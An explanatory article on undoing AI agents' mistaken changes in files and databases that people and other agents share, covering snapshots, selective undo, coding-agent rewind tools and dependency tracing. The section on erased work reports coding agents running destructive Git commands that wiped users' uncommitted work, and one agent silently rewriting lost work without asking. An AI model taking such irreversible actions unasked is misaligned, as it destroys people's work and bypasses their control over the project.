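# Rolling back an AI agent's changes when people and other agents share the environment

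## What has to be undone in a shared environment

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other systems. It edits files, updates databases, writes code and sends messages, often through many steps and with little supervision. Rolling back an agent's changes means removing their effects after someone finds that they were wrong. If nobody else was working on the files, someone can just restore an older copy. Rollback is much harder in a shared environment, which is any set of files, records, documents or services that people or other agents read and change while the agent is also changing them. Hours or days can pass before anyone notices a mistake, and everyone else keeps working in the meantime, so restoring the older copy would remove their work along with the mistake.

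The problem is older than AI agents. *Reflections on Undo*, a theoretical study of the undo command, mentions that other users may act on a shared object between one user's mistake and that user's decision to undo it, but sets this case aside on the ground that undo for a single user is complicated enough. Research on agents has also mostly left recovery aside. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

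### How an agent changes things

A language model by itself only produces text, so to change anything it needs tools, which are functions it can call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting models to tools, a program called a server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The model picks one and writes a call, for example to change a product's price, giving the product number and the new price. The server runs the call on the real database or file system and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. By then the change is in place, and anyone else who opens the product sees the new price.

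*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 public MCP tools into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (modifying something outside the agent). Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often agents called a tool. Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files.

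Servers can also attach labels to their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four, including one that marks tools as read-only and one that separates destructive changes from additive ones. Client programs mostly use the labels to decide whether to ask a person for confirmation. The labels are little help with recovery, because an additive change can do as much damage as a deletion. If an agent records a delivery that never arrived, it deletes nothing, but everyone who reads the stock figure afterwards works from a wrong number.

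### Snapshots, undo and transactions

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state at one moment. SNIA's *snapshot* entry, in the storage industry's dictionary, defines it as "a point in time copy of a defined collection of data", so it covers only what somebody chose to include. A full restore returns everything the snapshot covers to its saved state, no matter who has changed it since. According to Microsoft's *Revert a Database to a Database Snapshot*, a manual page for the SQL Server database, reverting loses all changes made after the snapshot.

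Selective undo removes the effects of chosen changes and keeps the later changes that others made. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, explains that when several people hold copies of the same history, an operation can't be undone by deleting it from that history, because nobody can rewrite a past that others have already received. Selective undo therefore has to produce a new change that takes the present state to the one that would exist if the unwanted operation had never happened.

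There are two basic ways to reverse a single change. One is to save the item's value from just before the change, called the pre-image, and write it back. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, give the example of an agent that raises a timeout setting from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards only the 60 is visible, so the undo needs a record of the 30. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, the right undo is to delete it. The other way is to apply an inverse operation that cancels the change, such as subtracting 20 after adding 20. Inverses often need saved data too. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, point out that a program can reverse "delete the character at position 10" only if it saved the character.

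Databases have a stricter arrangement, the transaction, which is a group of reads and writes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. If a transaction aborts, the database withdraws its changes, and no other transaction ever sees them. Once it commits, its changes are final, so only further transactions can alter their effects, as Gray (1981) pointed out in *The Transaction Concept*. An employer who has underpaid someone, for example, makes a second payment for the difference. Gray compared this with the old bookkeeping rule that accountants correct an error by adding an entry, never by altering the books.

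It is usually too late to abort an agent's mistaken change, though aborting would be the cleanest way to remove it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that agents use to update an SQLite database. Each update committed before the tool returned its result, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to abort.

After a commit, the only option left is often a compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action that has already taken effect, as a refund does for a charge. It may not return things to how they were. As Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* notes, a traveller who cancels a flight may not get the full fare back. Waghmare and Sufi therefore distinguish compensation from exact restoration, which they say requires three things: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and that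 no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that has emailed a wrong price to a customer can't meet the third condition, however good the backups are.

### Why undo is simple for one person

The undo command in an ordinary editor uses a history list. If one person performs operations A, B, C and D, the program stores them in that order, and undo works backwards from D.

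Undoing changes in reverse order ensures that each inverse can be applied. When the program reverses D, the document is in exactly the state that D left, so the inverse of D works. That restores the state that C left, so the program can then apply the inverse of C. Nothing built on C can interfere, because the program has already removed everything that came after it. However, anyone who wants to get rid of B must also give up C and D, or do them again. For a single author this is a nuisance, but all the work at stake is the author's own, and the author remembers what it was.

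In shared work, the operations after a mistake may not belong to the person undoing it. Prakash and Knister give the example of a history A1, B1, A2, B2, B3, in which a user called Ann made the A operations and other people made the B operations. To take back her last operation, A2, with ordinary undo, Ann would first have to reverse B2 and B3, which she did not make and may not know about. Yu adds that people at different sites can make changes in a collaborative editor at the same time, so no user can easily see a single meaningful sequence of operations to undo.

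### An example with one product and three writers

Suppose a shop keeps its product records and its draft quotes in one database. A snapshot taken at 10:00 holds a product with a price of 40, a stock of 100 units and a short description. After that:

1. Agent A wrongly raises the price to 60, and records a delivery of 20 units that never came. The stock now reads 120.
2. Mira, who works in the shop, rewrites the description and improves it.
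3. Agent B reads the price and drafts a quote for a customer: 10 units for 600.
4. Agent B records the sale of 5 units, on an order agreed the day before at the old price. The stock now reads 115.

Then somebody notices what Agent A did.

| | Snapshot at 10:00 | Now | After a full restore | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Stock | 100 | 115 | 100 | 95 |
| Description | old text | Mira's text | old text | Mira's text |
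| Quote for 10 units | none | 600 | none | 400 |

A full restore gets the price right and everything else wrong. Mira's text and the quote are gone. The stock figure of 100 looks sound, since it is what the record held in the morning, but 5 units have left the shop and the shelf holds 95. The right result is what the database would contain if Agent A had done nothing and the others had gone about the same work. (It assumes that Agent B would have quoted for 10 units at either price, which seems safe here and would not always be.)

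Waghmare and Sufi ran the same kind of test on real files. An agent edited a text file, a second writer changed it, and the researchers then restored the saved snapshot. They tested four versions of the file, each once with the later edit in a separate paragraph from the agent's and once with it on the same line. The restore erased the later edit in all eight cases. They conclude that a recovery test must measure both whether the mistake was removed and whether legitimate later changes survived. Comparing the file with the snapshot measures only the first, so a full restore gets a perfect score.

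### Three kinds of later change

Mira's new description is independent of everything Agent A did, since it touches a different field and Mira would have written the same words at any price. Sah and colleagues measured how much such independence helps when undoing changes that agents make to their own harness (the prompts, settings and tools around the model). In 300 tasks, they made one change, then a later valid one, then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 because it also wiped out the later change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300, provided the later change was in a different part of the harness.

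Agent B's sale changed the same stock figure after Agent A did, so the result now depends on how Agent A's change is undone. Writing back the pre-image gives 100 and loses the sale. Subtracting the 20 units gives 95, which is correct. This works because both agents added to or subtracted from the figure, and the order of such changes doesn't affect the total. If Agent B had instead counted the shelf and typed in 95, subtracting 20 would leave 75, and the correct undo would be to leave the figure alone. Sah and colleagues saw results drop even when the two changes were only close to each other. When the later change was to a different entry in the same part of the harness, restoring the touched values worked in 159 of 300 tasks.

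The quote relies on the price, because Agent B read the price as 60 and multiplied it by 10. When a later change read, used or assumed the result of an earlier one, the relation is called a dependency. Comparing where each agent wrote shows no clash here, since Agent A never touched the quote and Agent B never wrote to the price. Errors passed on through a dependency are also the most likely to survive a repair that looks careful. Someone could correct the price and the stock, keep Mira's text, and still leave the customer with a quote that is 200 too high.

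Sah and colleagues judged success by whether the later change was still there afterwards, so the 600 quote would count as a success. Waghmare and Sufi tested one simple form of dependency. An agent created a database table, another writer added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's work by dropping the table. This also deleted the row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

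A single change can belong to more than one kind. The sale of 5 units shares an item with the false delivery but doesn't rely on it, because the sale would have gone through with 100 in stock. A sale of 110 units would have shared the item and also relied on the delivery. Adjusting the stock figure couldn't fix that sale, since the shop never had 110 units to sell.

### What any recovery has to answer

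Someone repairing the product record needs to know which changes the agent made. In the example, both of Agent A's changes are wrong, but in practice an agent may have made forty changes that day, of which two were mistakes. If Agents A and B share a company account, the log may list both agents' changes under one name.

Whoever rolls back an agent's changes also needs to know what relied on them. The written values do not contain this information, so it has to come from a record of what each person or agent read, or from an informed guess afterwards. According to *Always-On Agents*, a later rollback has nothing to work from if the system did not record an action's consequences when it acted.

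The remaining question is who decides when undoing one change conflicts with keeping another, meaning that no mechanical procedure can do both. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024) describe a small example in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*. User A colours a black rectangle red, user B then colours it green, and A presses undo. Google Slides turns the rectangle black, discarding B's green. The whiteboard program Miro blocks the undo. Both behaviours are defensible for a rectangle, because B can pick green again in a second.

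More is at stake with prices and orders, and Microsoft advises bringing in a person when a decision is high-impact or hard to automate reliably. Suppose Mira had seen the price of 60 and raised it by 10%, to 66. Undoing Agent A's change could then mean returning the price to 40, setting it to 44 to keep Mira's 10% increase, or leaving it at 66 if Mira wanted that specific price. The database stores the price but not the reason for it, so somebody has to ask Mira.

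## Checking what a snapshot restore would erase

A full restore can destroy work that exists nowhere else, so somebody should first check what it would erase. The best-documented examples come from coding agents, because their makers publish manuals for the rollback commands and users describe losses on public forums.

Most coding agents work in folders managed by Git, a version control system that keeps a history of saved versions of a project, called commits (unrelated to the commit that ends a database transaction). An uncommitted edit exists only in the working folder, where the programmer and the agent both write. If a command overwrites the file, Git usually has no copy of the edit to restore.

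### Reports of erased work

Agents with terminal access can run three Git commands that may destroy uncommitted work. `git restore` returns chosen files to an earlier saved version, `git reset --hard` does this for every file that Git tracks, and `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track.

A user of the code editor Cursor describes one such loss in *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. The user showed the agent a list of edited files and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, which discarded several new bibliography entries. It may have been trying to follow the instruction, since restoring a file does keep it out of the next commit. A Cursor staff member confirmed that the agent had run the command and called this a known issue.

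Prejsnar (2026) reports another loss in Cursor. During a large restructuring of a Java program, the main agent started several subagents to do parts of the job, and they all edited the same working folder and overwrote each other's changes. The main agent tried to recover with commands like `git reset --hard` and `git clean`, which wiped earlier work that Prejsnar had never committed. It then rewrote the lost work without asking. In its reply, Cursor attributed the loss to a lack of coordination over which subagent could write where, and to the agent's ability to run terminal commands without approval.

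In the OpenAI forum post *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reports that the Codex coding agent "cleaned up" by restoring any file the user had edited while it was working.

These are users' own accounts, and someone who finds work missing can easily blame the wrong program. Cursor's staff accepted the two reports about Cursor, but only one user's account supports the report about Codex. The reports show that such losses happen, but not how often.

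### Four steps before a restore

The check starts with saving the current state somewhere the restore won't touch. The copy has to include uncommitted files and files that Git ignores. Another Cursor user reports in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that all the uncommitted work from a two-and-a-half-hour session vanished from the working folder. The user recovered it because the changes had gone into a stash, Git's store for work set aside, before the reset. Some programs make this copy automatically. According to *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Nous Research's Hermes Agent snapshots the current state before every rollback, so the user can reverse the rollback.

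The next step is to compare the saved copy with the older snapshot. In the shop example, the two differ in the price, the stock, the description and the quote. The comparison should also list anything that exists only in the snapshot, because a restore would bring back records that someone has since deleted on purpose.

A count of changes doesn't tell users whether a restore would erase their own work. Before a rewind, Qoder's coding agent displays only how many files it will revert and how many lines were added and deleted, such as 3 files with 42 lines added and 17 deleted. Hermes can show the changed text itself. A user of Google's Antigravity coding tool asked for the same thing in a *Bug Report*, after its restore command deleted files that it should have returned to older versions.

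Some changes won't appear in the comparison because the snapshot didn't include the affected files. Hermes and GitHub's Copilot both leave out files larger than 10 MB by default. IBM's *Rollback*, the manual page for its coding agent Bob, lists database files, logs, images and some configuration files among the files Bob's snapshots omit. If the agent damaged one of these, the restore will finish normally and leave the damage in place.

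Then somebody has to work out who made each change. Agent A is responsible for the price in the shop, Mira for the description, and Agent B for the quote, while both agents changed the stock figure. The values don't show who changed them, so this information has to come from logs of the agents' tool calls, from the edit history, or from asking people.

An agent's own list of what it changed may be incomplete. Sah and colleagues tested a way to catch omissions using 300 changes to an agent's harness. Each change came with a declaration of what it would affect, from which they removed at least one affected item. Their program compared the harness before and after each change and traced the operations as they ran. It caught all 300 omissions and raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations. But nobody else was changing the harness between the two copies. In a shared environment, comparing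 a morning copy with an evening copy would also attribute Mira's description to the agent. Taking the copies immediately before and after each tool call makes this much less likely.

The last step is to choose between a full restore and two narrower kinds:

- A partial restore returns only chosen items, usually those the agent changed.
- A conditional restore returns an item only if it still holds what the agent left there.

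A full restore is fine if the agent made every change it would erase, or if the other changes are so few that people can easily redo them from the saved copy. It also produces a state that once existed, so the parts fit together at least as well as they did then. A partial or conditional restore can produce a combination of old and new items that never existed.

In the shop, restoring only the price would remove one of Agent A's mistakes and keep everyone else's work. The stock figure would still need an inverse operation, and the quote would stay at 600.

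### What coding agents restore

Until August 2026, GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, performed a full restore. It took a snapshot whenever the user entered a prompt. GitHub warned in that version's manual that a rewind reverted every change made after the snapshot, including the user's manual edits, and deleted any new files, whether or not Git tracked them. GitHub also explained that the program then permanently deleted the chosen snapshot and every later one. Users could not undo a rewind because the program kept no copy of the state it had replaced.

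On 7 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a rewind that keeps later edits. Copilot now records which files it changes and restores only those. According to GitHub's revised manual, the rewind skips any file whose contents no longer match what Copilot last wrote, and a message afterwards reports that files were skipped or how many. The same page still carried the old warning about the entire workspace, which contradicts the steps below it. Anyone with valuable uncommitted work would be wise to try the command on a scratch folder first.

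Anthropic's Claude Code performs a partial restore. It saves a copy of a file before its editing tools change it, and each prompt that starts a turn creates a checkpoint the user can return to. Anthropic tells developers that a rewind deletes the files Claude created and returns the files Claude modified to their contents at the checkpoint. Files that only a person edited stay as they are.

This protection ends once Claude and a person have both edited the same file. Anthropic's *Checkpointing* explains that checkpoints normally don't capture manual edits or edits from other sessions, unless they touch files that the current session has also modified. If Claude edits a page and Mira then adds a paragraph to it, rewinding to before Claude's edit also removes Mira's paragraph.

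| Kind of restore | Example | File only the agent edited | File only a person edited | File the agent edited, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Copilot CLI before August 2026 | restored | restored, edit lost | restored, person's edit lost |
| Partial | Claude Code | restored | kept | restored, person's edit lost |
| Conditional | Hermes Agent; Copilot CLI since August 2026 | restored | kept | kept, agent's edit included |

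The table covers files that an agent changed with its editing tools. Agents also change files by running shell commands, which are instructions typed into a terminal, and a rollback often misses those changes. Claude Code doesn't track a file that only a shell command changed, so a rewind doesn't restore it. Google's *Rewind*, the manual page for its Gemini CLI agent, likewise warns that a rewind covers changes made with the editing tools but not those made through the shell.

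Claude Code also usually doesn't capture edits made by subagents, so a rewind restores only the files that the main agent had already edited in the conversation. Suppose the main agent changes a function and three subagents adapt the files that call it. A rewind could restore the old function but leave the subagents' edits in place, and the program would probably stop working. The user would then have to revert those edits through Git.

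A restore can also affect files outside the project folder through symbolic links. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere, perhaps one that another project uses. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind in Claude Code could write or delete through such a link. It now skips links and reports how many it skipped. A comparison that covers only the project folder could miss this damage, so the check needs to follow links to the files they point to.

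### The ledger of the agent's last writes

Hermes Agent uses a ledger of content hashes to decide which files to restore. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and in practice any edit, even to one letter, gives a different one. The program can therefore tell whether a file has changed without storing another full copy.

Suppose the shop's website has a delivery page, a returns page and a contact page, each in its own file:

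1. Before the agent's first edit of the turn, Hermes takes a snapshot of all three pages.
2. The agent changes the delivery page and the returns page. After each successful write, Hermes computes the new file's hash and stores it in the ledger.
3. Mira corrects a phone number on the contact page and adds a paragraph to the returns page.
4. The user asks for a rollback. Hermes saves the present state, then computes the hash of each file again and compares it with the ledger.
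5. The delivery page still matches, so Hermes restores the old version. The returns page no longer matches, and the contact page has no entry because the agent never wrote it. Hermes skips both and lists them for the user.

Mira's work is safe, but the returns page still contains the agent's mistake. A hash shows only that the file has changed, so a page in which Mira fixed one comma is treated the same as one she rewrote entirely. In Waghmare and Sufi's eight file tests, a full restore erased the later edit every time. A ledger would have kept all eight later edits but removed none of the agent's. Someone has to separate the two edits by hand or with a merge program, such as the one `git revert` uses for committed code.

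Skipping a file can also break the files around it. If an agent renames a function in ten files and a programmer then edits one of them, the rollback returns nine files to the old name and skips the tenth, which still uses the new one. Each decision is correct for its own file, but the program no longer runs. The list of skipped files is therefore worth treating as a list of unfinished repairs. Hermes also has an `--all` option that ignores the ledger and performs a full restore. The snapshot from step 4 makes that less risky than it was in the old Copilot.

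A less obvious weakness of the ledger is that it compares the present file with the agent's last write, but the snapshot may be older than several writes. Suppose the agent had edited the returns page again after Mira added her paragraph, and had left the paragraph in place. The ledger would then hold the hash of a version that includes the paragraph. The present file would match that hash, so a rollback to the first snapshot would delete the paragraph. This follows from the rule that Nous Research and GitHub both document, which skips a file only if it no longer matches the agent's last write.

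Recording a second hash just before each write would expose the problem. If the file doesn't match what the agent last left there, somebody else has edited it since. A person then needs to decide whether to roll back past that point. Rolling back to a later checkpoint that already contains Mira's paragraph would also be safe.

The opposite error is also possible. Nous Research documents ledger entries for the agent's two file-editing tools, but a shell command that rewrites a file triggers only a snapshot. A file the agent changed through the shell would then look like one a person had edited, and the rollback would keep the agent's mistake. This is the better error because a leftover mistake can still be corrected, but the user has to know that "kept your hand-edits" may refer to the agent's changes.

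In practice, two defaults matter more than any of this. Hermes takes no snapshots unless the user has turned them on, and the rollback command automatically does a full restore if the ledger is empty, perhaps because the snapshots date from an earlier version of the program. The command that protected Mira's pages in one project could erase them in another, so it makes sense to check the preview every time.

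### How the methods compare in a test

Sah and colleagues also tested a third method on their 300 undo tasks, besides a full restore and a partial restore of only the touched values. They had a language model write a recovery program for each change to the agent's harness. The program first records the values it will need and later runs a series of restore commands.

To succeed, a method had to remove the first change, keep the later one and leave everything else as it was.

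| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part | Average saved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 1,165 bytes |
| Restore of touched values | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 | 178 bytes |
| Recovery program written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 | 394 bytes |

The recovery programs did worse than the plain partial restore in both conditions, and they never succeeded on a task where the partial restore failed. They also needed more than twice as much saved data. They are meant for cases where a saved value can't simply be written back, such as an open network connection, but this test didn't show that they do better there. If a system can save each value before the agent changes it, there is little reason to have a model work out how to undo the change.

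Both methods did much worse when the later change was in the same part of the harness. For example, that part might be an ordered list of small programs that each handle a request in turn. The first change adds one program to the list and the later change adds another. If the saved value is the whole list, restoring it removes both. This probably happened in many of the failures. As with the returns page, the system saves and restores a larger unit than people change. Saving single fields or lines instead of whole records or files would avoid some of these clashes, though an entry's position in a list can still depend on its neighbours.

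The figures come from a test under favourable conditions. The state was an agent's own configuration, which was small enough to save completely, and the values touched by the first change were known exactly. The changes were also made one at a time, whereas in a shared environment somebody may still be making changes while the restore runs.

### Making the check and the write one step

Suppose a program is about to restore the product's price from 60 to 40. It reads the price and finds 60, the value Agent A left. Mira then sets the price to 45 for a sale, and the program overwrites it with 40. The check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by the time the program acted on it.

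To prevent this, the check and the write must be atomic, which means that no other writer can act between them. A database can do this with a single command:

`UPDATE products SET price = 40 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 60`

The database finds the row, checks the price and changes it as one operation, then reports how many rows it changed. One means the restore succeeded, and zero means the price was no longer 60, so somebody needs to look at it before anything else happens. If several items must be restored together, the program can put all the conditional updates in one transaction and abort it if any update changes no rows.

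Comparing values fails in one case. Mira might have set the price to 45 and then deliberately put it back to 60. The command above would find 60 and restore 40. A version number that goes up with every write solves this, because the program can restore the old price only if the version is still the one Agent A produced. Every writer has to update the number, including people who edit the database directly.

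Files are harder, since ordinary file systems have no command that replaces a file only if its contents match a given hash. A program can use a lock to make other programs wait, but this works only on programs that check for the lock. Hermes has a lock for its snapshots and restores that coordinates Hermes processes, but the text editor in which Mira has the page open doesn't check for that lock. Copilot won't rewind while its session has work in progress, which stops that session's agent from writing during the restore, but other people and agents can still write to the folder.

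None of the checks described here detect text that someone has typed but not yet saved, because it exists only in the editor's memory and the file on disk still matches the ledger. IBM warns that restoring a snapshot in Bob overwrites unsaved changes. In other editors, Mira may put the agent's mistake back if she saves an hour after the rollback, because the text on her screen still contains it.

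An edit that arrives after the safety copy is made but before an ordinary overwrite is lost, because it is in neither the copy nor the restored file. A program can reduce this risk by renaming the current file, which most file systems do in one step, and checking the renamed file before putting the old version in place. The renamed file then includes any edit Mira saved just before the rename. For a folder of files, the surest method is still to have people save their work, pause the other agents, and only then make the safety copy and restore. Agents that work in separate copies of the folder avoid most of this problem, since a restore in one copy doesn't affect the others.

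## Finding the later changes that depend on the agent's

A conditional update can safely put the product's price back to 40, but the quote Agent B calculated from the wrong price stays at 600. To find that quote and anything since based on it, whoever does the recovery has to trace where the agent's values were used. Database researchers developed a method for this in the late 1990s to recover from attacks, and it works the same way when the bad change is a mistake.

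### The dependency graph

One change *reads from* another if it reads an item that the other change was the last to write. Agent B's quote reads from Agent A's price change because Agent A wrote the price of 60 that Agent B read. If Mira had changed the price back to 40 before Agent B read it, the quote would read from Mira's change instead.

A dependency graph has a point for each change and an arrow from each change to every later one that reads from it. A change is affected if you can reach it from a bad change by following any number of arrows. Suppose Agent C adds up all the open quotes in the evening to forecast next month's income. Agent C never read the price, but its forecast is too high because the quotes are too high.

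| Change | Items read | Items written | Reads from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A raises the price | price | price | earlier, sound data | bad |
| Agent A records the delivery | stock | stock | earlier, sound data | bad |
| Mira rewrites the description | description | description | earlier, sound data | unaffected |
| Agent B drafts the quote | price | quote | Agent A's price change | affected |
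| Agent B records the sale | stock | stock | Agent A's delivery | affected |
| Agent C makes the forecast | quote | forecast | Agent B's quote | affected |

A program can find the affected changes without drawing the graph. It goes through the log once, starting at the first bad change, and keeps a list of damaged items:

1. If a change is bad, or has read a damaged item, the program marks it and adds everything it wrote to the list.
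2. If any other change overwrites a damaged item, the program takes that item off the list.

In the shop, this finds the quote and the forecast, which are both wrong. It also marks the sale, because a program has to read the stock figure before subtracting 5 from it. But the sale happened and should stay. An arrow shows only that a bad value could have influenced a later change, not that the change would have been different without it.

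The result also depends on how much detail the log keeps about each read. If the shop's software loads the whole product record whenever someone opens it, the log will record that Mira read the price, and the program will mark her description too.

### Damage assessment in databases

*Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) applies this method to transactions that an attacker has already committed. In its example of twelve transactions, two are bad and four good ones depend on them, directly or through others. Recovery restores the earlier values of everything those six wrote and keeps the work of the other six. The four good transactions are lost, so somebody may have to do them again.

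Only a read that comes after the bad write spreads the damage. If Agent B had read the price before Agent A raised it, the quote would be sound, even though both agents used the same item.

The main obstacle is that ordinary databases record what each transaction wrote but not what it read. Jajodia and colleagues describe several ways to get this information. The database can log reads, either in its main log or in a separate one. Alternatively, someone can prepare a profile of each type of transaction, which a program later uses to work out what a particular transaction must have read. Profiles suit software with a fixed set of functions, such as "record a sale". An agent that writes its own database queries has no such profile, so the database has to log its reads as they happen.

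Damage can also stop spreading without deliberate repair if a *blind write* replaces the damaged item without reading it first. For example, if Agent B enters a fresh shelf count, the stock figure is clean again, and so is anything that reads it later.

A write can look blind in the log even though it depended on an earlier read. If Mira sees a price of 60 on her screen and types in 66, the database may log her reading and her typing as two unrelated transactions. The new price would then look clean, although she calculated it from the bad one.

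Some of the algorithms let other people keep using the database during the repair, so a new transaction may read a damaged item before it is repaired. The program therefore has to keep checking for new damage while it removes the old, and it needs a way to determine when the repair is complete.

### Keeping good changes that read a bad value

Undoing every change that a dependency graph links to the agent's would discard Agent B's sale. Jajodia and colleagues save changes like it by moving good transactions ahead of the first bad one in the history, without altering the final state, and then removing the bad ones from the end.

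Their basic rule lets a transaction T move later, past a group of transactions R, if nothing in R reads an item that T wrote:

writes(T) ∩ reads(R) = ∅

Moving a transaction can change what it does. In one of their examples, a bad transaction adds 5 to y if x is above 0, and a good one then lowers x from 1 to 0. If the bad transaction ran second, x would already be 0 and y would not change. The rewritten history would then end in a different state from the real one, and a compensating action designed for the real state might no longer work. When they move a transaction, they therefore attach the values it originally read, here x = 1, and call these values a *fix*.

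The basic rule provably keeps exactly the transactions that a dependency graph leaves unmarked. Saving more transactions requires looking at what they do. A further rule, called *can precede*, also lets a good transaction move ahead of a bad one if swapping them always gives the same final state.

The sale only subtracts from the stock, so the recovery program can put it before the false delivery in the history. The sale then takes the stock from 100 to 95, and the delivery takes it to 115, the figure now in the database. Removing the delivery leaves 95. If the program removes it by restoring the old value of 100, it must then subtract the sale again.

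The rule is strict because the swap has to work from every possible starting state. Suppose the sales program first checks that there is enough stock. If the shelf starts empty, a sale of 5 units succeeds after a delivery of 20 but fails before it. The general rule therefore rejects the swap, even though the shop had 100 units that morning. A check against the actual figures would accept the swap, but would still reject it if the sale were 110 units, because that sale needs stock from the delivery.

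Two other relations are useful when people have been working around a mistake. A later transaction *covers* an earlier one if the final state is the same whether or not the earlier one ran, as when someone enters a new shelf count. A later transaction *inverts* an earlier one if it cancels it completely. If Mira has already noticed the false delivery and subtracted 20 units, a recovery program that misses her correction would subtract them again and leave 75.

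All of these rules except the basic one require knowing what each transaction does. A developer can work this out once, in advance, for a tool that only adds to or subtracts from a stock figure, but this is much harder when an agent can write any query or edit any text.

### Tracing changes through files and programs

Much of what agents change isn't in a database. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, a program that traces dependencies through a whole computer. Taser uses a log of the requests that processes (running programs) make to the operating system. It marks a process as *tainted* if the process reads a damaged file, and it marks any file that a tainted process writes to. Taint also spreads when a tainted process starts another process, sends it a message, or communicates over a network connection.

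Recovery in Taser starts with something that looks wrong, such as a strange file. Taser searches the log backwards for what could have caused it, and an administrator picks the true source from the results. Taser then searches forwards from that source and marks everything that may depend on it. To repair a marked file's contents, it restores the version in an older snapshot and replays the writes made before the first tainted one.

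Following every possible link would mark far too much, so Taser offers several policies, each ignoring more links than the last. Goel and colleagues tested three of them on a machine that ran a photo gallery website with simulated users. They staged four attacks and two administrator mistakes, and attempted recovery after one day and after one week. They then determined by hand what Taser should have marked, about 1,800 repairs across the six cases.

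| Policy | Links it ignores | Good changes wrongly marked after a week | Bad changes missed after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restore, for comparison | none; it reverts everything since the attack | 2,557 to 5,338 in each case | 0 |
| NoI | messages and signals between processes | 23 in all | 0 |
| NoIAN | also reads of file names and attributes, such as permissions | 11 in all | 2 in all |
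| NoIANC | also reads of file contents | 0 | 6 in all |

All three policies did far better than a full restore, though none was best in every case. Waiting a week made little difference to their accuracy.

In one attack, the attacker made a professor's grades file writable by everyone, and a student changed the grades. A second student then copied the changed file and created two unrelated files. NoIANC missed the copy because it ignores reads of file contents. NoI marked the copy but also tainted the second student's whole login session, including the two unrelated files. NoIAN classified everything correctly, marking the copy but not the unrelated files.

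In the photo gallery case, NoI and NoIAN each wrongly marked 11 changes, while NoIANC made no errors. An administrator can't tell which policy will work best without already knowing how the damage spread.

The low error counts also depended on some manual tuning. In one case, an attacker had edited the computer's password file, which the system reads at every login, so NoI and NoIAN marked everything anyone did after logging in. Goel and colleagues put the file on a *white list*, so that Taser would still repair it but would no longer treat anything that read it as tainted. This removed the false alarms, but it also caused NoIAN to miss the attacker's second login two days later and two files downloaded during it, because the attacker had logged in with an account added to the password file.

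*Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, a 2006 workshop paper, describes Taser's method as efficient but coarse, and also uses the password file as an example. In an agent's project, a shared task list or an instruction file that every agent reads at the start would cause the same problem. Putting either one on a white list would be risky if the mistake had spread through it.

### How conflicts reached a person

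If Taser ignores a real link, a good change may depend on something that the recovery will remove. In one test, an administrator installed a media player in the wrong place. The installer created a folder for browser plugins, and the administrator later saved a PDF reader in it. NoI removed the PDF reader along with the rest of the installation. The other two policies kept it, so they had to keep its folder too.

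Taser keeps such a folder but adds `.nonexistent` to its name, to show that no legitimate action created it. If somebody deleted a file or folder after an attacker had tampered with it, Taser restores it with `.removed` added to its name, in case the tampering caused the deletion. If an attacker deleted a file and its owner made a new one with the same name, Taser keeps both and adds a version number to the old one. The user gets a list of the suspect items and decides what to do with them.

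These labels settle conflicts over names, but Taser can't separate good and bad edits inside one file. In the database attack, an intruder deleted some records and legitimate users kept adding others. Taser restored the database files to their state just before the deletion and reported a conflict over everything written afterwards. Goel and colleagues could not recover those later records. Their results still show no wrongly marked changes for this case under any of Taser's three policies, so the error counts understate what users lost.

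### Marking too much or too little

If a program marks too many later changes as dependent on the agent's and then undoes everything it marked, it removes good work. If it marks too few, a mistake stays in a system that everyone believes is repaired, and people keep building on that mistake.

Taser's developers found it useful to run all the policies and compare the results. A change that every policy marked was almost certainly bad, so the administrator had to examine only the changes that some policies marked and others did not. After a week, NoI and NoIANC differed on 29 changes across all six cases, few enough for a person to check by hand.

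The same approach would work in the shop. A program could automatically correct the changes that a narrow rule marks, and show Mira those that only a broad rule marks. If the broad rule marked too much, she would lose some time instead of some of her work. This stops being practical when the broad rule marks thousands of changes, which can easily happen with agents.

### Why agents make this harder

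A language model works from its context, which is all the text available to it: instructions, files it has opened, tool results, and its own earlier output. Anything in the context may influence anything the model writes next. A log can show that the agent read the price at 11:00, but it can't show which of the agent's later actions the price influenced.

Suppose Agent B reads the wrong price, drafts the quote, and spends the afternoon in the same session writing 30 product descriptions. A database log would connect only the quote to the price, but the price may have affected the descriptions too. Agent B might have called the product "premium" after seeing that it cost 60. A cautious rule would mark all 30 descriptions as dependent on the price, along with everything other agents wrote after reading them, which could be most of the day's work by evening.

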